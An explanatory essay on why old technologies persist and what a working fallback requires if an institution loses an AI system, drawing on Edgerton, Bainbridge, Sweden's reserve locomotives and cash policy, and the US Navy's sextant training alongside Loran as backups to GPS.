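# Persistence of older technologies and the feasibility of working without AI

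## Old technologies in use and what a working fallback requires

Older technologies often stay in use for decades after newer ones arrive. Armies bought horses in bulk long after they had tanks, and shops still take cash from customers who carry cards. This persistence bears on whether an institution that has handed work to an artificial intelligence (AI) system could go back to its older methods if it lost the system. It may lose the system because the system fails, the supplier withdraws it or a government orders it switched off.

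Whether an institution can work without AI depends partly on how long it has to adjust. *AI dependence* is a state in which an institution cannot deliver its service at an acceptable level without AI. *Reversibility* is whether an institution can return to working without a technology within a tolerable time and cost. A hospital might depend on AI this week, because tomorrow's patients would go untreated without it, but still be able to rebuild its older routines over a year. Whether a year is tolerable depends on what happens to patients in the meantime.

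Old methods rarely die out, but this is weaker evidence than it first seems that they will be available when someone needs them.

### The long life of old machines

In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton (2006) argued that most histories of technology are really histories of invention. They date each technology by its first appearance, although its heaviest use typically comes decades later. Edgerton proposed studying *technology-in-use* instead, meaning the technologies people use, whatever their age.

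His simplest example is steam power, which textbooks associate with the industrial revolution but which was more important in 1900 than in 1800, in both relative and absolute terms. Britain consumed much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s. Another example is the B-52 bomber. In March 2004, a B-52 from the 1950s carried aloft NASA's experimental X-43A, which flew at about seven times the speed of sound and made news around the world as a mark of progress. The same B-52 had carried NASA's rocket planes in the 1960s. Edward Tenner, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 2007, added that B-52s dropped 31 per cent of all US bombs in the first Gulf War, almost thirty years after the last one left the factory.

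The German army relied heavily on horses in the Second World War, though most people picture it as a force of tanks. Edgerton counts 590,000 army horses in 1939, 625,000 assembled for the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, and 1.2 million at the beginning of 1945. Panzerworld's *Horses in the German Army* gives the High Command's total for March 1939 as 590,250, about one horse for every six soldiers. According to an article on the history website Lone Sentry, only 52 of Germany's 322 divisions were armoured or motorised in November 1943.

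The German army could keep getting horses because the surrounding economy had never stopped using them. Germany had another 3 million horses outside the army in 1939, and as the war went on the army seized farm horses from the countries it conquered. Horses also need land. Edgerton notes that Britain and the United States used about a third of their agricultural land to support horses when farm horse use was at its peak. An army that wanted to return to horses today would have to find the animals, the fodder and people who could drive a team, without a civilian economy of that kind to supply them.

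Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a French historian of science who credits Edgerton's influence, applies the argument to energy. In *More and More and More*, Fressoz (2024) argues that energy sources accumulate, each helping people to produce the others, instead of coal replacing wood and oil replacing coal. People now burn around 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year, three times as much as a century ago, and miners dug 95 per cent of all coal after 1900. Coal mining also required large amounts of timber for the props that held up the tunnels. In the CNRS News interview *The myth of energy transition* (2025), Fressoz said British mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year in the early twentieth century. A century earlier, the British had burned 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood.

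He notes that in 1860 half the French companies that used steam also had another engine, usually a water-powered one, which looks like an ideal fallback. If a boiler failed, an owner with both could presumably keep some machines running, as long as the river was high enough. Both engines were in ordinary use, so nobody had to relearn how to run the older one.

But because of the same interdependence, an old technology can be in wide use and still fail as a fallback, if its users now need the new technology to run it. Loggers now work with chainsaws, diesel-powered machines and synthetic fertiliser, as Fressoz told CNRS News. A country that lost its oil could not turn to wood on anything like the present scale, because it needs oil to fell and haul the wood. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which a single fault disables both the main system and its backup.

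Energy history is also limited in what it can show about institutions. Fressoz mostly counts materials, and he accepts that machines do disappear: electric light made the kerosene lamp obsolete, and diesel engines replaced steam engines in the 1920s and 1930s. An office that loses its AI system needs a method of working, and methods seem more like machines, which can disappear, than like materials such as wood, which remain in use.

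Tenner's main complaint about Edgerton was that he only indirectly addresses the most puzzling question, which is why old technologies are still so prevalent. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the book to a new case, because a list of survivors isn't enough to predict which of today's methods will survive or whether one that has disappeared could come back. Tenner suggested some causes, including that cheap computing can prolong the life of older machinery. For example, engineers have used computer analysis to improve the fit between railway wheels and rails. That explanation is plausible, but it raises the common-mode problem again, because a railway modernised in this way is an old technology that now depends on computing.

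Edgerton also says little about the rise of new information and communication technologies, as T. D. Wilson observed in a 2008 review of the book for Information Research. These are the technologies closest to AI. Most of Edgerton's evidence concerns physical things, such as engines, animals, weapons and drugs, so it applies to clerical and professional judgement only by analogy.

### Still in use, or in need of a restart

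While a technology remains in use, suppliers make its parts and sell its consumables, and its users get practice through their daily work without anyone planning it. Once people have abandoned it, anyone who wants to restart it has to find another source of parts, consumables and practice. Edgerton's evidence overwhelmingly concerns technologies still in use, so it only indirectly supports the hope that institutions could restart those they have dropped.

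Two of his medical examples show the difference. Condom sales in the United States fell rapidly in the early 1960s as women took up the contraceptive pill, and British use declined from the early 1970s. After AIDS emerged, world production capacity rose from 4.9 billion condoms a year in 1981 to 12 billion in the mid-1990s. That increase started from factories that were already running.

India had 75 million malaria cases and 800,000 deaths in 1951. Spraying with the insecticide DDT began in 1953 and cut cases to 50,000 by 1961. DDT was cheap and quick, and it did not require the detailed, prolonged local work of earlier campaigns, which had combined drainage and water control with drugs. Edgerton thinks the shallowness of the DDT campaign probably helped malaria survive, since surveillance was weak and grew weaker. By the late 1970s India had perhaps 50 million cases again. The World Health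 Organization brought back older tactics, manufacturers had to increase production of old drugs, and health workers paid new attention to mosquito nets. The older methods could be restarted, but this happened after the disease had rebounded, and the delay accounted for much of the harm.

Edgerton's passage most relevant to AI discusses a press article that imagined a world without computers and concluded that it would barely work. In Edgerton's view, the writer had instead imagined every existing computer suddenly stopping. A world that had never had computers would have used and improved punched-card machines, slide rules, and teams of people with desk calculators. Edgerton is right to measure an invention's importance by its advantage over the best alternative. But an institution that suddenly loses AI is in the situation he sets aside. It has only the alternatives it kept, without the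 decades of development they would have had in a world without AI.

Some institutions deliberately keep older, usually simpler devices for when the preferred one breaks down. Edgerton calls these *reserve technologies* and gives the example of a paraffin lamp in a house with electric light. Cash and celestial navigation (fixing a ship's position from the sun and stars) can play the same role. The equipment is still there, but few people use it. Edgerton adds that reserve technologies have become much less common in rich countries because the main systems have become more reliable.

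### The parts of a fallback

*Fallback capacity* is the ability to keep a service running, usually at lower volume or quality, when the normal system is unavailable. It requires the old equipment, supplies, written procedures, practised people, enough staff for the volume of work, and the authority to switch over.

Another of Edgerton's reserve technologies is the hand-powered steering gear that ships carried in case the main gear failed. It serves as an example here, and the details below are illustrative.

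| Part | On the ship | How it can fail while the rest is sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | The hand gear | Rust has seized it |
| Supplies | Grease, pins, spare cable | Nobody has restocked them for years |
| Written procedures | Steps for disconnecting the powered gear and engaging the hand gear | The steps describe the ship before its last refit |
| Practised people | Sailors who have steered by hand in a heavy sea | The crew has read the steps and never tried them |
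| Enough staff | Sailors to work the gear in relays | A crew sized for powered steering tires within hours |
| Authority | An officer who may order the change | The officer on watch waits for permission |

In an office or hospital, the written part is usually a *downtime procedure*, the method for working while a computer system is unavailable. It is the easiest part to show an inspector, but it is not evidence that the other five parts are in place.

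The service needs all six parts at once, so a moderate weakness in each can make the whole fallback unreliable. If each part is ready 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six are ready together only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Real parts are not independent, since one budget cut can remove the spares, the drills and the surplus staff together. The fallback would therefore probably work more often than this estimate suggests, but when it fails, several parts are likely to need rebuilding at the same time.

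A manual fallback can fail for lack of staff even if everyone remembers how to do the work. Suppose ten clerks each process 100 claims a day with software and could each process 20 by hand. If the software stops, the office's capacity falls from 1,000 claims a day to 200. It would need fifty clerks to keep up, but it has only ten, partly because it bought the software to save on wages. Training would not close that gap. The office would have to hire or borrow staff, or decide which four-fifths of the claims will wait.

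The parts of a fallback also take different amounts of time to restore. Managers can settle who has authority in an afternoon and buy equipment in weeks or months, if anyone still makes it. Rebuilding people's skills generally takes longest, and a decline in skill is the hardest to see from outside, because an operator who has lost a skill looks the same as one who has kept it.

### How people lose the skills they need in an emergency

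The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of this worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process industries but takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

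Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like a beginner. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

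Cognitive skills decline as well. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through using it and seeing the results. Even a fully skilled operator needs time to catch up on what the plant is doing, and someone called in when an automated plant is in trouble doesn't have that time. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

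*Skill decay* is the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice, whatever the reason for the lack. *Deskilling* is skill decay caused by handing the task to a machine. *Never-skilling* is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because a machine did the task while they trained. Bainbridge described this last problem without using the term. The automated plants of her day were monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

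A lapsed expert may need a refresher course, while someone who never learned needs the full training and a teacher who can still do the job. An institution can therefore handle its first outage comfortably with veterans in charge, yet be much less prepared for the same outage fifteen years later, even with the same equipment and manuals.

Manuals cannot replace practical skill, because much skilled work rests on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people have not written down, sometimes because they cannot. Bainbridge pointed out that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility in an emergency, so managers expect operators to fill in the gaps even though they have trained them to follow instructions.

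She herself suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impossible. Simulators cannot be programmed with faults that nobody has thought of, so she concluded that training should aim at general strategies for such cases. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training because ordinary work provides so little practice. Taken with Edgerton's remark about reserve technologies, this suggests that reliability weakens a fallback because owners stop keeping the old equipment and the people who remain stop having occasions to use it.

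Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and she did not measure how anyone's skills declined over time. Researchers have since done this with airline pilots. The plants she wrote about also differ from most workplaces that use AI. Plant operators often had only minutes or seconds to respond, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. A law office that loses a drafting tool has at least a few hours, so the loss of fine timing matters less there. Losing knowledge that forms only through use should matter about as much as it did in the plants. Never-skilling perhaps matters more, since junior staff in such offices learn largely by doing the routine work that AI can take over.

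One of her ironies may apply more strongly to AI than to the controllers of 1983. She asked how a human can decide which of a computer's decisions to accept if the computer was installed because human judgement is not good enough for the task. The fallback has the same problem. Where AI does work that no human could do before (*supersession*), there is no manual method to write down or practise, and the institution can only do without the result.

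## Steam locomotives and cash kept as reserves

Sweden has paid to keep two reserve technologies of the kind Edgerton described. During the Cold War it stored steam locomotives in sheds in case a war stopped its other trains, and it is now trying to keep notes and coins in circulation in case card payments fail. The locomotives stood idle for decades, while people still spend cash every day, so the two cases allow a comparison between storing an old technology and continuing to use it.

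### Locomotives in locked sheds

Sweden kept some steam locomotives for an emergency while withdrawing large numbers of them in the early years of the Cold War. Steam locomotives need only solid fuel and water, while electric railways stop when the power fails and diesel engines need oil, which an enemy might cut off. Hans Högman, who runs a website on Swedish history, puts the reserve at a few hundred engines. They stood in anonymous corrugated sheds on railway land, often in isolated places in the centre and north of the country, according to The Railway Magazine's *Sweden disbands final strategic steam reserve locos* (2016). Rails ran into the sheds but did not connect to the nearby main lines, so a crew would have had to join the track before an engine could leave.

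Most of the engines went to buyers, museums or scrapyards in the 1990s, after the Cold War. The last two left storage in June 2016, and a crew lit a fire in one of them, No. 954, for the first time in 45 years. By evening it had enough pressure to blow its whistle. The crew then had to drop the fire because of trouble with the injectors, which force water into the boiler, so the engine could not have pulled a train.

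The episode is also uncertain evidence about how storage affects a machine. A photographer who posts as Peider SwissTrip recorded an excursion that month on which two engines, apparently the same ones, came out of a shed at Litsnäset, north of Östersund. The organisers had advertised that the engines had spent about fifty years in military sheds, but the photographer doubted this.

Drivers may have been harder to find than locomotives. Western Pacific (2012), a Swedish member of a model-railway forum, wrote that the army had always known where its locomotives were, but that very few drivers still knew how to run one. The source is a hobbyist, but the dates make the claim plausible. According to Högman, the last steam locomotives left service in 1963, so a driver who was 25 that year would have been 52 in 1990.

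Finland and the Soviet Union also kept steam locomotives in reserve. Stories of a hidden British reserve have circulated for years, but nobody has produced evidence that it existed.

### Cash falls to one purchase in twenty

Swedes have largely stopped using cash for everyday purchases, though Sweden has not abolished it. The Riksbank, the country's central bank, regularly asks people how they paid for their last purchase in a shop. About 40 per cent had used cash in 2010, 10 per cent in 2023 and 5 per cent in September 2025, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). Cards, including those on phones, accounted for about 92 per cent. In Norway, the figure for cash is 2 per cent, while in the euro area cash remains the most common way to pay in shops.

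The network that handles cash has shrunk as well. The Swedish Government's *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), the bill that became this year's cash law, reports that the number of places to withdraw cash fell by about 20 per cent between 2020 and 2025, to 3,373. The number of bank counters that accept deposits fell by about 85 per cent between 2017 and 2024. Six large banks are legally required to provide cash services, but none of them still does so at its own branches. They leave the work to Bankomat, a company that banks own jointly and that runs cash machines. Loomis, a security firm, is practically the only company that collects takings from shops and sells them change, and no law requires it to continue.

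Even the count of 3,373 overstates access to cash. ICA supermarkets made up about 41 per cent of the withdrawal points in December 2025, but they pay out cash only to customers of two banks, and only when there is enough in the till.

The Riksbank has been adding wholesale cash capacity, opening depots in Malmö and Sundsvall in 2025 and early 2026. It also now lets Bankomat and Loomis store Riksbank-owned notes and coins at their own premises. These changes put cash in more parts of the country and save the two companies some transport.

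### Why each cash payment costs more

A cash system has large fixed costs. Depots, cash machines, armoured vans and guards cost nearly as much when few people use them as when many do. The Riksbank's *Cost of payments in Sweden* (2023) adds up the time and other resources that households, businesses and payment companies spent on each way of paying in 2021. The 315 million cash payments cost SEK 4,210 million, or about SEK 13.4 each (€1.30 at that year's exchange rate), compared with SEK 4.4 for a card payment.

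Counting out notes takes longer than tapping a card, and the study included that time, so part of the gap is unrelated to scale. But scale matters too. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024* (2024) attributes the rise in the cost of a cash payment since 2009 to the small number of people who still use cash.

This can reinforce itself. Suppose a district's machines, vans and counting rooms cost SEK 1 million a year regardless of use, and each payment costs another SEK 5 in time and handling.

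| Stage | Fixed cost per year (SEK) | Payments per year | Cost per payment (SEK) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 10 |
| Use halves | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 15 |
| Use halves again | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 25 |
| Half the outlets close | 500,000 | 50,000 | 15 |
| People who lost their outlet give up cash | 500,000 | 25,000 | 25 |

The closures lower the cost per payment only until customers react. The district ends up with half its outlets and an eighth of its original payments. Each payment then costs as much as it did before the closures, so the operator has the same reason to close more outlets.

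Swedish banks similarly cut their annual cash costs by around 80 per cent between 2009 and 2021. Lower cash use accounted for part of this, but the banks also handed all their cash machines to Bankomat, and the major ones stopped handling cash at their branches. Closing outlets eliminates their fixed costs, but it also removes capacity that the country might want in an emergency.

Shops have similar fixed costs. They need change in the till and a way to bank the takings, even if hardly anyone pays in cash. A third of the small businesses in the Riksbank's 2025 survey refused cash, and about half of those had stopped taking it within the past five years. But their main reason was the security risk, followed by the time cash takes and the difficulty of depositing it, so the cost per payment is only part of the explanation. About one in three people who had wanted to pay cash in a shop had been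 refused, which gives them less reason to carry it.

The 2021 figures also allow a rough estimate of what Sweden pays to keep cash in use. If all 315 million cash payments had been card payments at SEK 4.4 each, they would have cost about SEK 1.4 billion instead of SEK 4.2 billion. The difference is SEK 2.8 billion a year, or about SEK 270 per inhabitant. Not all of this is the cost of preparedness, since many people paid in cash because they preferred it or had no alternative.

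### When payments fail

The Riksbank wants cash to remain in use for two reasons. Some people cannot use digital services or get a bank account, and a country that pays almost entirely by card and phone is vulnerable to cyber-attacks, power cuts and failures of data links.

On 28 April 2025, the power went out across mainland Spain and Portugal around midday, and many people didn't get it back until night. Card terminals and cash machines stopped working in much of both countries, and many of the shops that stayed open could take only cash. People carrying cash could buy food and water, but those without it had trouble withdrawing any because cash machines use the same electricity supply as card terminals. This common-mode failure suggests that the useful reserve in a power cut is the cash people already hold.

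In March 2026 the Riksbank recommended for the first time that households keep about SEK 1,000 per adult at home in mixed denominations. It based this amount on a week's spending on food. About eight in ten people already have some cash at home.

If people now use cash for one shop purchase in twenty, using it for all of them during a long failure of electronic payments would mean twenty times the normal number of cash payments. The vans, tills and stocks of change needed to handle them have shrunk along with demand. More realistically, people would use cash for food and medicine and postpone other purchases.

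Many businesses also rely on a backup that may fail along with the main system. In the Riksbank's survey, 86 per cent of small businesses said they could take payments without their regular internet connection, most often naming cash and Swish, a mobile payment app owned by Swedish banks. But Swish also needs an internet connection, so it helps only if the phone network is still working.

Sweden has also seen cash fail as a fallback. In 2025 Bankomat took over the job of filling its cash machines, which it had long paid Loomis to do. Between May and September, up to 30 per cent of its machines were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few that worked. The harm was limited because cards still worked. If cards had failed in the same months, people would have had to rely on a cash network that was already short of working machines.

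Throughout those months the banks met their legal target for withdrawals, which allows no more than 0.3 per cent of the population to live over 25 kilometres from a withdrawal point. According to the county board that monitors payment services, they could do this largely because the ICA supermarkets counted as withdrawal points. The target measures only distance, not how many people each point can serve. The supervising agency calculated that the banks could remove 838 cash machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still comply.

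### The duty to accept cash

The target dates from January 2021, when the duty on the large banks took effect. A duty on shops followed on 1 July 2026. Under the law described in *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*, a notice from the Swedish parliament, food shops and pharmacies must accept cash at staffed checkouts. Banks must offer consumers places to deposit cash and provide businesses with services for getting change and depositing their takings.

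Shops' duty to accept cash covers payments of up to about SEK 5,900 and 25 coins. It does not apply to kiosks, petrol-station shops or stores that have only self-service tills. A shop may refuse cash if it cannot keep its staff safe, or if the cost of handling cash would force it to close. It may also refuse an individual payment for an acceptable reason, such as a full till.

The main objection was that this burdens businesses with a service few customers want. The pharmacies' association pointed out that most of its members' revenue comes from prescription medicines with regulated prices and margins, so higher handling costs would reduce profits. The bankers' association said that cash services have no viable business model and that the state should be responsible for the basic infrastructure. The financial supervisor added that people who now depend on cash would gain more from easier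 digital tools.

The Swedish Government replied that the duty to accept cash would add no costs for shops, because nearly all already meet it. In a trade association's 2024 survey, 97 per cent of grocery retailers accepted cash, and an official inquiry found no pharmacy that refused it. The exemptions would protect the shops that the duty might hurt.

The Council on Legislation, which reviews draft laws, used the same fact against the bill. It called the bill unnecessary because shops already did what it required, and ineffective because it included no supervisor, no penalties and no right that customers could enforce. Ministers answered that as fewer customers pay in cash, shops have less reason to accept it and each cash payment costs more. A duty to maintain the present service would therefore cost shops less than a duty to restore it later.

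The Government seems right about timing, since rebuilding a closed network would presumably cost more than keeping one open. Its answer on enforcement is weaker, because ministers said that shops are best placed to judge how to meet the duty, which leaves a shop that wants to stop taking cash to decide whether it qualifies for an exemption. In its motion *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:199 Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt*, the Green Party (Miljöpartiet) asked for a plan to add supervision and sanctions. The Riksdag passed the law without them and asked the Government to investigate whether some public services should also have to take cash.

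The law can slow the closures, but it cannot make customers pay in cash. If use keeps falling, the cost per payment will keep rising and more shops will be able to claim the cost exemption. The Riksbank's advice to households to use cash regularly may therefore matter as much as the legal duty. The bank argues that regular use keeps cash handling going and helps people recognise genuine notes.

### Cards that work without a connection

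Sweden has also tried to make its main payment system less likely to fail. Normally a shop's terminal contacts the bank that issued the card, which checks the payment. In an offline payment, the customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the card's chip approves the purchase up to a set amount, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*. The terminal stores the transaction and, when the connection returns, sends it to the company that processes the shop's card payments. That company pays the shop, and the customer's bank takes the money from the customer's account.

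The Riksbank aimed to have offline card payments working by 1 July 2026 for essential goods, in disruptions lasting up to seven days. It considered the technology fairly well in place. The open questions in its *Payments Report 2025* (2025) included how to curb abuse and who should bear the loss if a customer turned out to have no money. Banks, card networks and retailers reached an agreement with the Riksbank in October 2025, and the Riksbank announced in *Offline card payments* (2026) that the scheme had started on schedule. The scheme covers most Visa and Mastercard cards that seven issuers have given to adults, who can use them offline to buy food, medicine, and fuel at staffed petrol stations. An offline version of Swish was still under investigation.

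This fallback is cheap because customers and shops already own nearly everything it needs, but it requires the physical card and the PIN. Phones accounted for 18 per cent of people's most recent in-store purchases in 2025, twice the share in 2023, and someone who pays only by phone may leave the card at home and forget the PIN. The terminals also need electricity, so a long power cut could stop offline card payments along with ordinary ones.

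### Storage compared with daily use

The stored locomotives presumably cost little to keep, since they needed little more than a shed, but nobody could be sure they would run. The crew of No. 954 discovered the injector trouble only when they lit the fire, and in a war they would have discovered it when they needed the train. Cash is much more expensive to maintain, but daily use exposes its faults. When Bankomat's machines failed in 2025, customers and authorities found out under normal conditions, and Bankomat could fix the problem while people paid by card.

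An organisation that hands work to AI has a similar choice. It can keep its old procedures on file and hope they still work, or it can keep sending some cases, perhaps one in twenty, to staff who work without the system. The second option costs more per case, and that cost will probably rise as the share of cases shrinks, so managers will be tempted to cut that share a little every year.

Keeping some casework manual is in one way easier for the organisation than keeping cash in use is for Sweden. An office can often decide by itself how many cases its staff handle by hand, whereas cash works only while customers, shops and banks all keep accepting it. But almost anyone can pay with a banknote after years without touching one, while professional judgement is harder to recover, and handling one case in twenty by hand may be too little practice to preserve it.

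## Sextants and Loran as backups to satellite navigation

Before satellite navigation, ships far from land found their position with sextants, and later also with Loran, a network of radio transmitters on the ground. The Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of US satellites, made both seem unnecessary. From the late 1990s governments cut sextant training and switched off the transmitters, but some later wanted both back. The US Navy began teaching sextant navigation again after five years. Britain lost the use of Loran for navigation in 2015 and does not expect full coverage from a new network until 2032.

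### Three ways to find a ship

A navigator with a sextant measures the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the point on the Earth directly beneath that body at that moment. If a star is 50 degrees above the horizon, it is 40 degrees from overhead, so the ship lies somewhere on a circle around that point with a radius of 40 degrees of arc, or 2,400 nautical miles. A second star gives a second circle. The circles cross in two places, usually so far apart that the navigator knows which is right. Because the Earth is turning, a clock error of four seconds can move the calculated position by a nautical mile.

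Loran stations transmit radio pulses at precisely known times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so if a pulse from station A arrives 100 millionths of a second before one sent at the same time from station B, the ship is 30 kilometres closer to A. All the points that are 30 kilometres closer to A than to B form a curve on the chart. Another pair of stations gives another curve, and the ship is where the two cross, so a position requires at least three stations. GPS also relies on the arrival times of radio signals, but its transmitters are in orbit.

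A skilled navigator with a sextant can fix a position to within about 1.5 miles, according to an instructor cited in AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. The U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *LORAN-C General Information* gives the accuracy of Loran-C, the version in use until 2010. An expert panel's report, *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran* (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009), gives the accuracy of its modernised successor, eLoran.

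| Method | Accuracy | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sextant, almanac and clock | About 1.5 miles | Clear sky, a visible horizon and a practised navigator |
| Loran-C | Better than 0.25 nautical miles (460 metres) | Three stations in range and a receiver |
| eLoran | 10 to 20 metres near a port with a monitoring station | The same, plus the monitoring station |
| GPS | Within feet | A clear view of several satellites and no interference |

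GPS also distributes precise time, which telephone networks and stock exchanges rely on. eLoran can do this too, accurate to about 50 billionths of a second. Celestial navigation can replace only some uses of GPS, because a sextant cannot distribute time.

### The Navy drops the sextant and brings it back

The US Naval Academy had taught celestial navigation for more than a century when it cut the required course in 1998. A curriculum review had judged the course outdated, and the academy added lessons on computer navigation. Accounts differ on when the teaching stopped completely. AP reported that some lessons continued for a few years. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's announcement of the subject's return, says it was removed in 2006. The Navy also ended all celestial navigation training in the fleet that year.

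Officers' experience seemed to support the decision. Ryan Rogers, later an instructor at the academy, studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 before navigating aboard a cruiser, where he never needed a sextant.

The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in celestial navigation in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015. AP attributed the change to fear of cyber-attacks, though Arneson thought ordinary equipment failures were more likely. The Navy was also writing a course for enlisted quartermasters, who help navigate ships, and expected to finish it in 2016.

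The academy brought back much less than it had cut. In the 1990s midshipmen took sights with a sextant and worked out the position themselves, sometimes entering 20 figures for each star. The new version was three hours of theory within a broader course, and a spokeswoman told the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator that students did not learn to use the sextant. The Navy's school for surface officers in Newport, Rhode Island, devoted 26 hours to the subject, including sextant practice.

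Rogers estimated that the Navy had gone about ten years without teaching celestial navigation. Some lieutenants in 2015 had therefore never learned it, which made this a case of never-skilling.

### Who still knew how to do it

The Navy could resume teaching celestial navigation quickly partly because others had kept teaching and using it. The US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, had never dropped the subject, and one of its instructors, Captain Timothy Tisch, shared materials with the Naval Academy. The Coast Guard Academy had dropped it only from 2005 to 2008, according to a 2017 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, and its cadets used sextants on a training ship, the *Eagle*. Yachtsmen were still buying sextants as backups, and the Naval Academy had kept its own sextants.

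An attempt to preserve the skill through retired experts was less successful. Terry Carraway, a former Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep in touch with people who could teach celestial navigation in an emergency. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002 because, Carraway told AP, the old navigators had died. Kings Point lasted longer as a source of teachers because it kept training new navigators.

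It is harder to establish how well the retrained officers can use a sextant. AP, Arneson and Ocean Navigator describe hours of teaching, topics and written tests, but none reports how close an officer's sextant position came to the true one. The Naval Institute article suggests that officers practised little at sea. Coast Guard policy required the largest classes of ship to stay proficient, but the article gives experienced mariners' judgement, rather than a measurement, that most sextants got more attention during annual property inventories than from watch officers.

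A navigator's skill with a sextant would be easy to measure while GPS is working. The navigator could take sights for a week without looking at the GPS display, and someone else could then compare the results with the GPS positions. Lin (2015), in *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats*, recalled a Navy captain who planned to drill a cruiser's crew in working without electronics after a 1997 exercise exposed weaknesses in military networks. Lin thought the armed forces should do this far more widely. Drills would also provide the regular practice that restored classes in celestial navigation do not. Pilots similarly lack regular practice in manual flying.

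### The transmitters go off the air

In December 2006, a panel chaired by Bradford Parkinson reported to the US Government on the future of Loran. Parkinson was one of the principal designers of GPS, so he had no obvious reason to favour the older system. The panel unanimously recommended finishing the upgrade to eLoran and keeping it for twenty years. Engineers had already completed about 70 per cent of the upgrade, at a cost of $159 million.

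eLoran was attractive partly because it would demand no skill from the user. The panel noted that navigators' traditional skills were declining as GPS left them fewer chances to practise. A combined receiver would switch to eLoran automatically if it lost the satellite signals, and the navigator would keep using the same display.

The Department of Homeland Security announced in February 2008 that eLoran would be the national backup. Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009) reported that a year later the department requested no money for Loran. The White House budget volume *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* estimated that ending Loran would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. The Coast Guard switched off 19 of its 24 stations on 8 February 2010 and planned to close the rest by October.

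Loran had also lost most of its users. NCSLI Measure's *The End of an Era* (2010) described a deadlock in which manufacturers would not build eLoran receivers until the government committed to the system, but it was nearly impossible to show that the system was useful without receivers. Parkinson's panel had warned that making no decision would effectively close the system, since nobody would buy equipment for a service that might disappear.

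The lighthouse authorities of Britain and Ireland began a trial eLoran service for ships in October 2014, using a transmitter at Anthorn in north-west England and eight others in north-west Europe. France and Norway switched off their transmitters on 31 December 2015. Without those signals the service could no longer give a position, according to Irish Lights' *eLORAN Trial Discontinued* (2015), so the authorities ended it the same day. The French and Norwegian governments had apparently found too few users, according to *Loran Off Air In Most of Europe* (2016) by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS. Anthorn kept transmitting, but a single station can provide only time.

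### Jamming and spoofing

GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to make receivers report a false position or time (spoofing).

In early 2007, soon after Parkinson's panel had reported, Navy technicians in San Diego switched on a test signal that accidentally disrupted GPS around the harbour and up to 10 miles inland for about three hours. The disruption shut down two mobile-phone base stations, degraded more than 150 others and knocked out a pager network for emergency workers. Ships lost the system they use to broadcast their positions to each other, because it needs GPS time. Investigators took about 36 hours to estimate the source of the interference, and they placed it on the wrong side of the bay.

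Deliberate interference has since become common. Russia began regularly jamming and spoofing GPS across the Baltic and northern Europe at the end of 2023, according to GPS World's *UK's PNT foresight could presage world leadership and profits*. In its review of 2025, King's College London's *Reflections on UK spacepower* described the loss of satellite navigation in the war in Ukraine as routine and noted more reports of interference in the Nordic countries. In August 2026, Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* reported severe jamming and spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia still runs an eLoran network that may reach the strait, so some maritime experts are considering it as an alternative for ships.

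Loran is much harder to jam than satellite navigation because its ground stations are so powerful, and a sextant can't be jammed because it receives no radio signal. A sextant is too inaccurate to guide a ship into harbour, but it can show a crew in open water that their GPS position is wrong by 20 miles. This makes it particularly useful against spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may appear to work perfectly, whereas a jammed one normally loses its position. But the crew has to take a sight before anything seems wrong, which is another reason to practise routinely.

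### Britain starts again

The British Government published a ten-point plan for protecting navigation and timing in October 2023, but promised only to develop a proposal for eLoran. In May 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked companies what a national system might involve (*eLoran Programme*, 2025), stressing that it was not yet buying anything. It expected a contract to run from April 2027 to December 2030, with a first service in early 2028.

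Ministers allocated £71 million in November 2025 to begin the programme, according to the UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*. By August 2026 the government had committed to four transmitters in addition to Anthorn and was looking for sites. In a paper for the International Maritime Organization, it said it had the funding to cover England, Wales and the Channel by 2030, and Scotland, Ireland and the North Sea from 2032. France has agreed to join, which may bring those dates forward.

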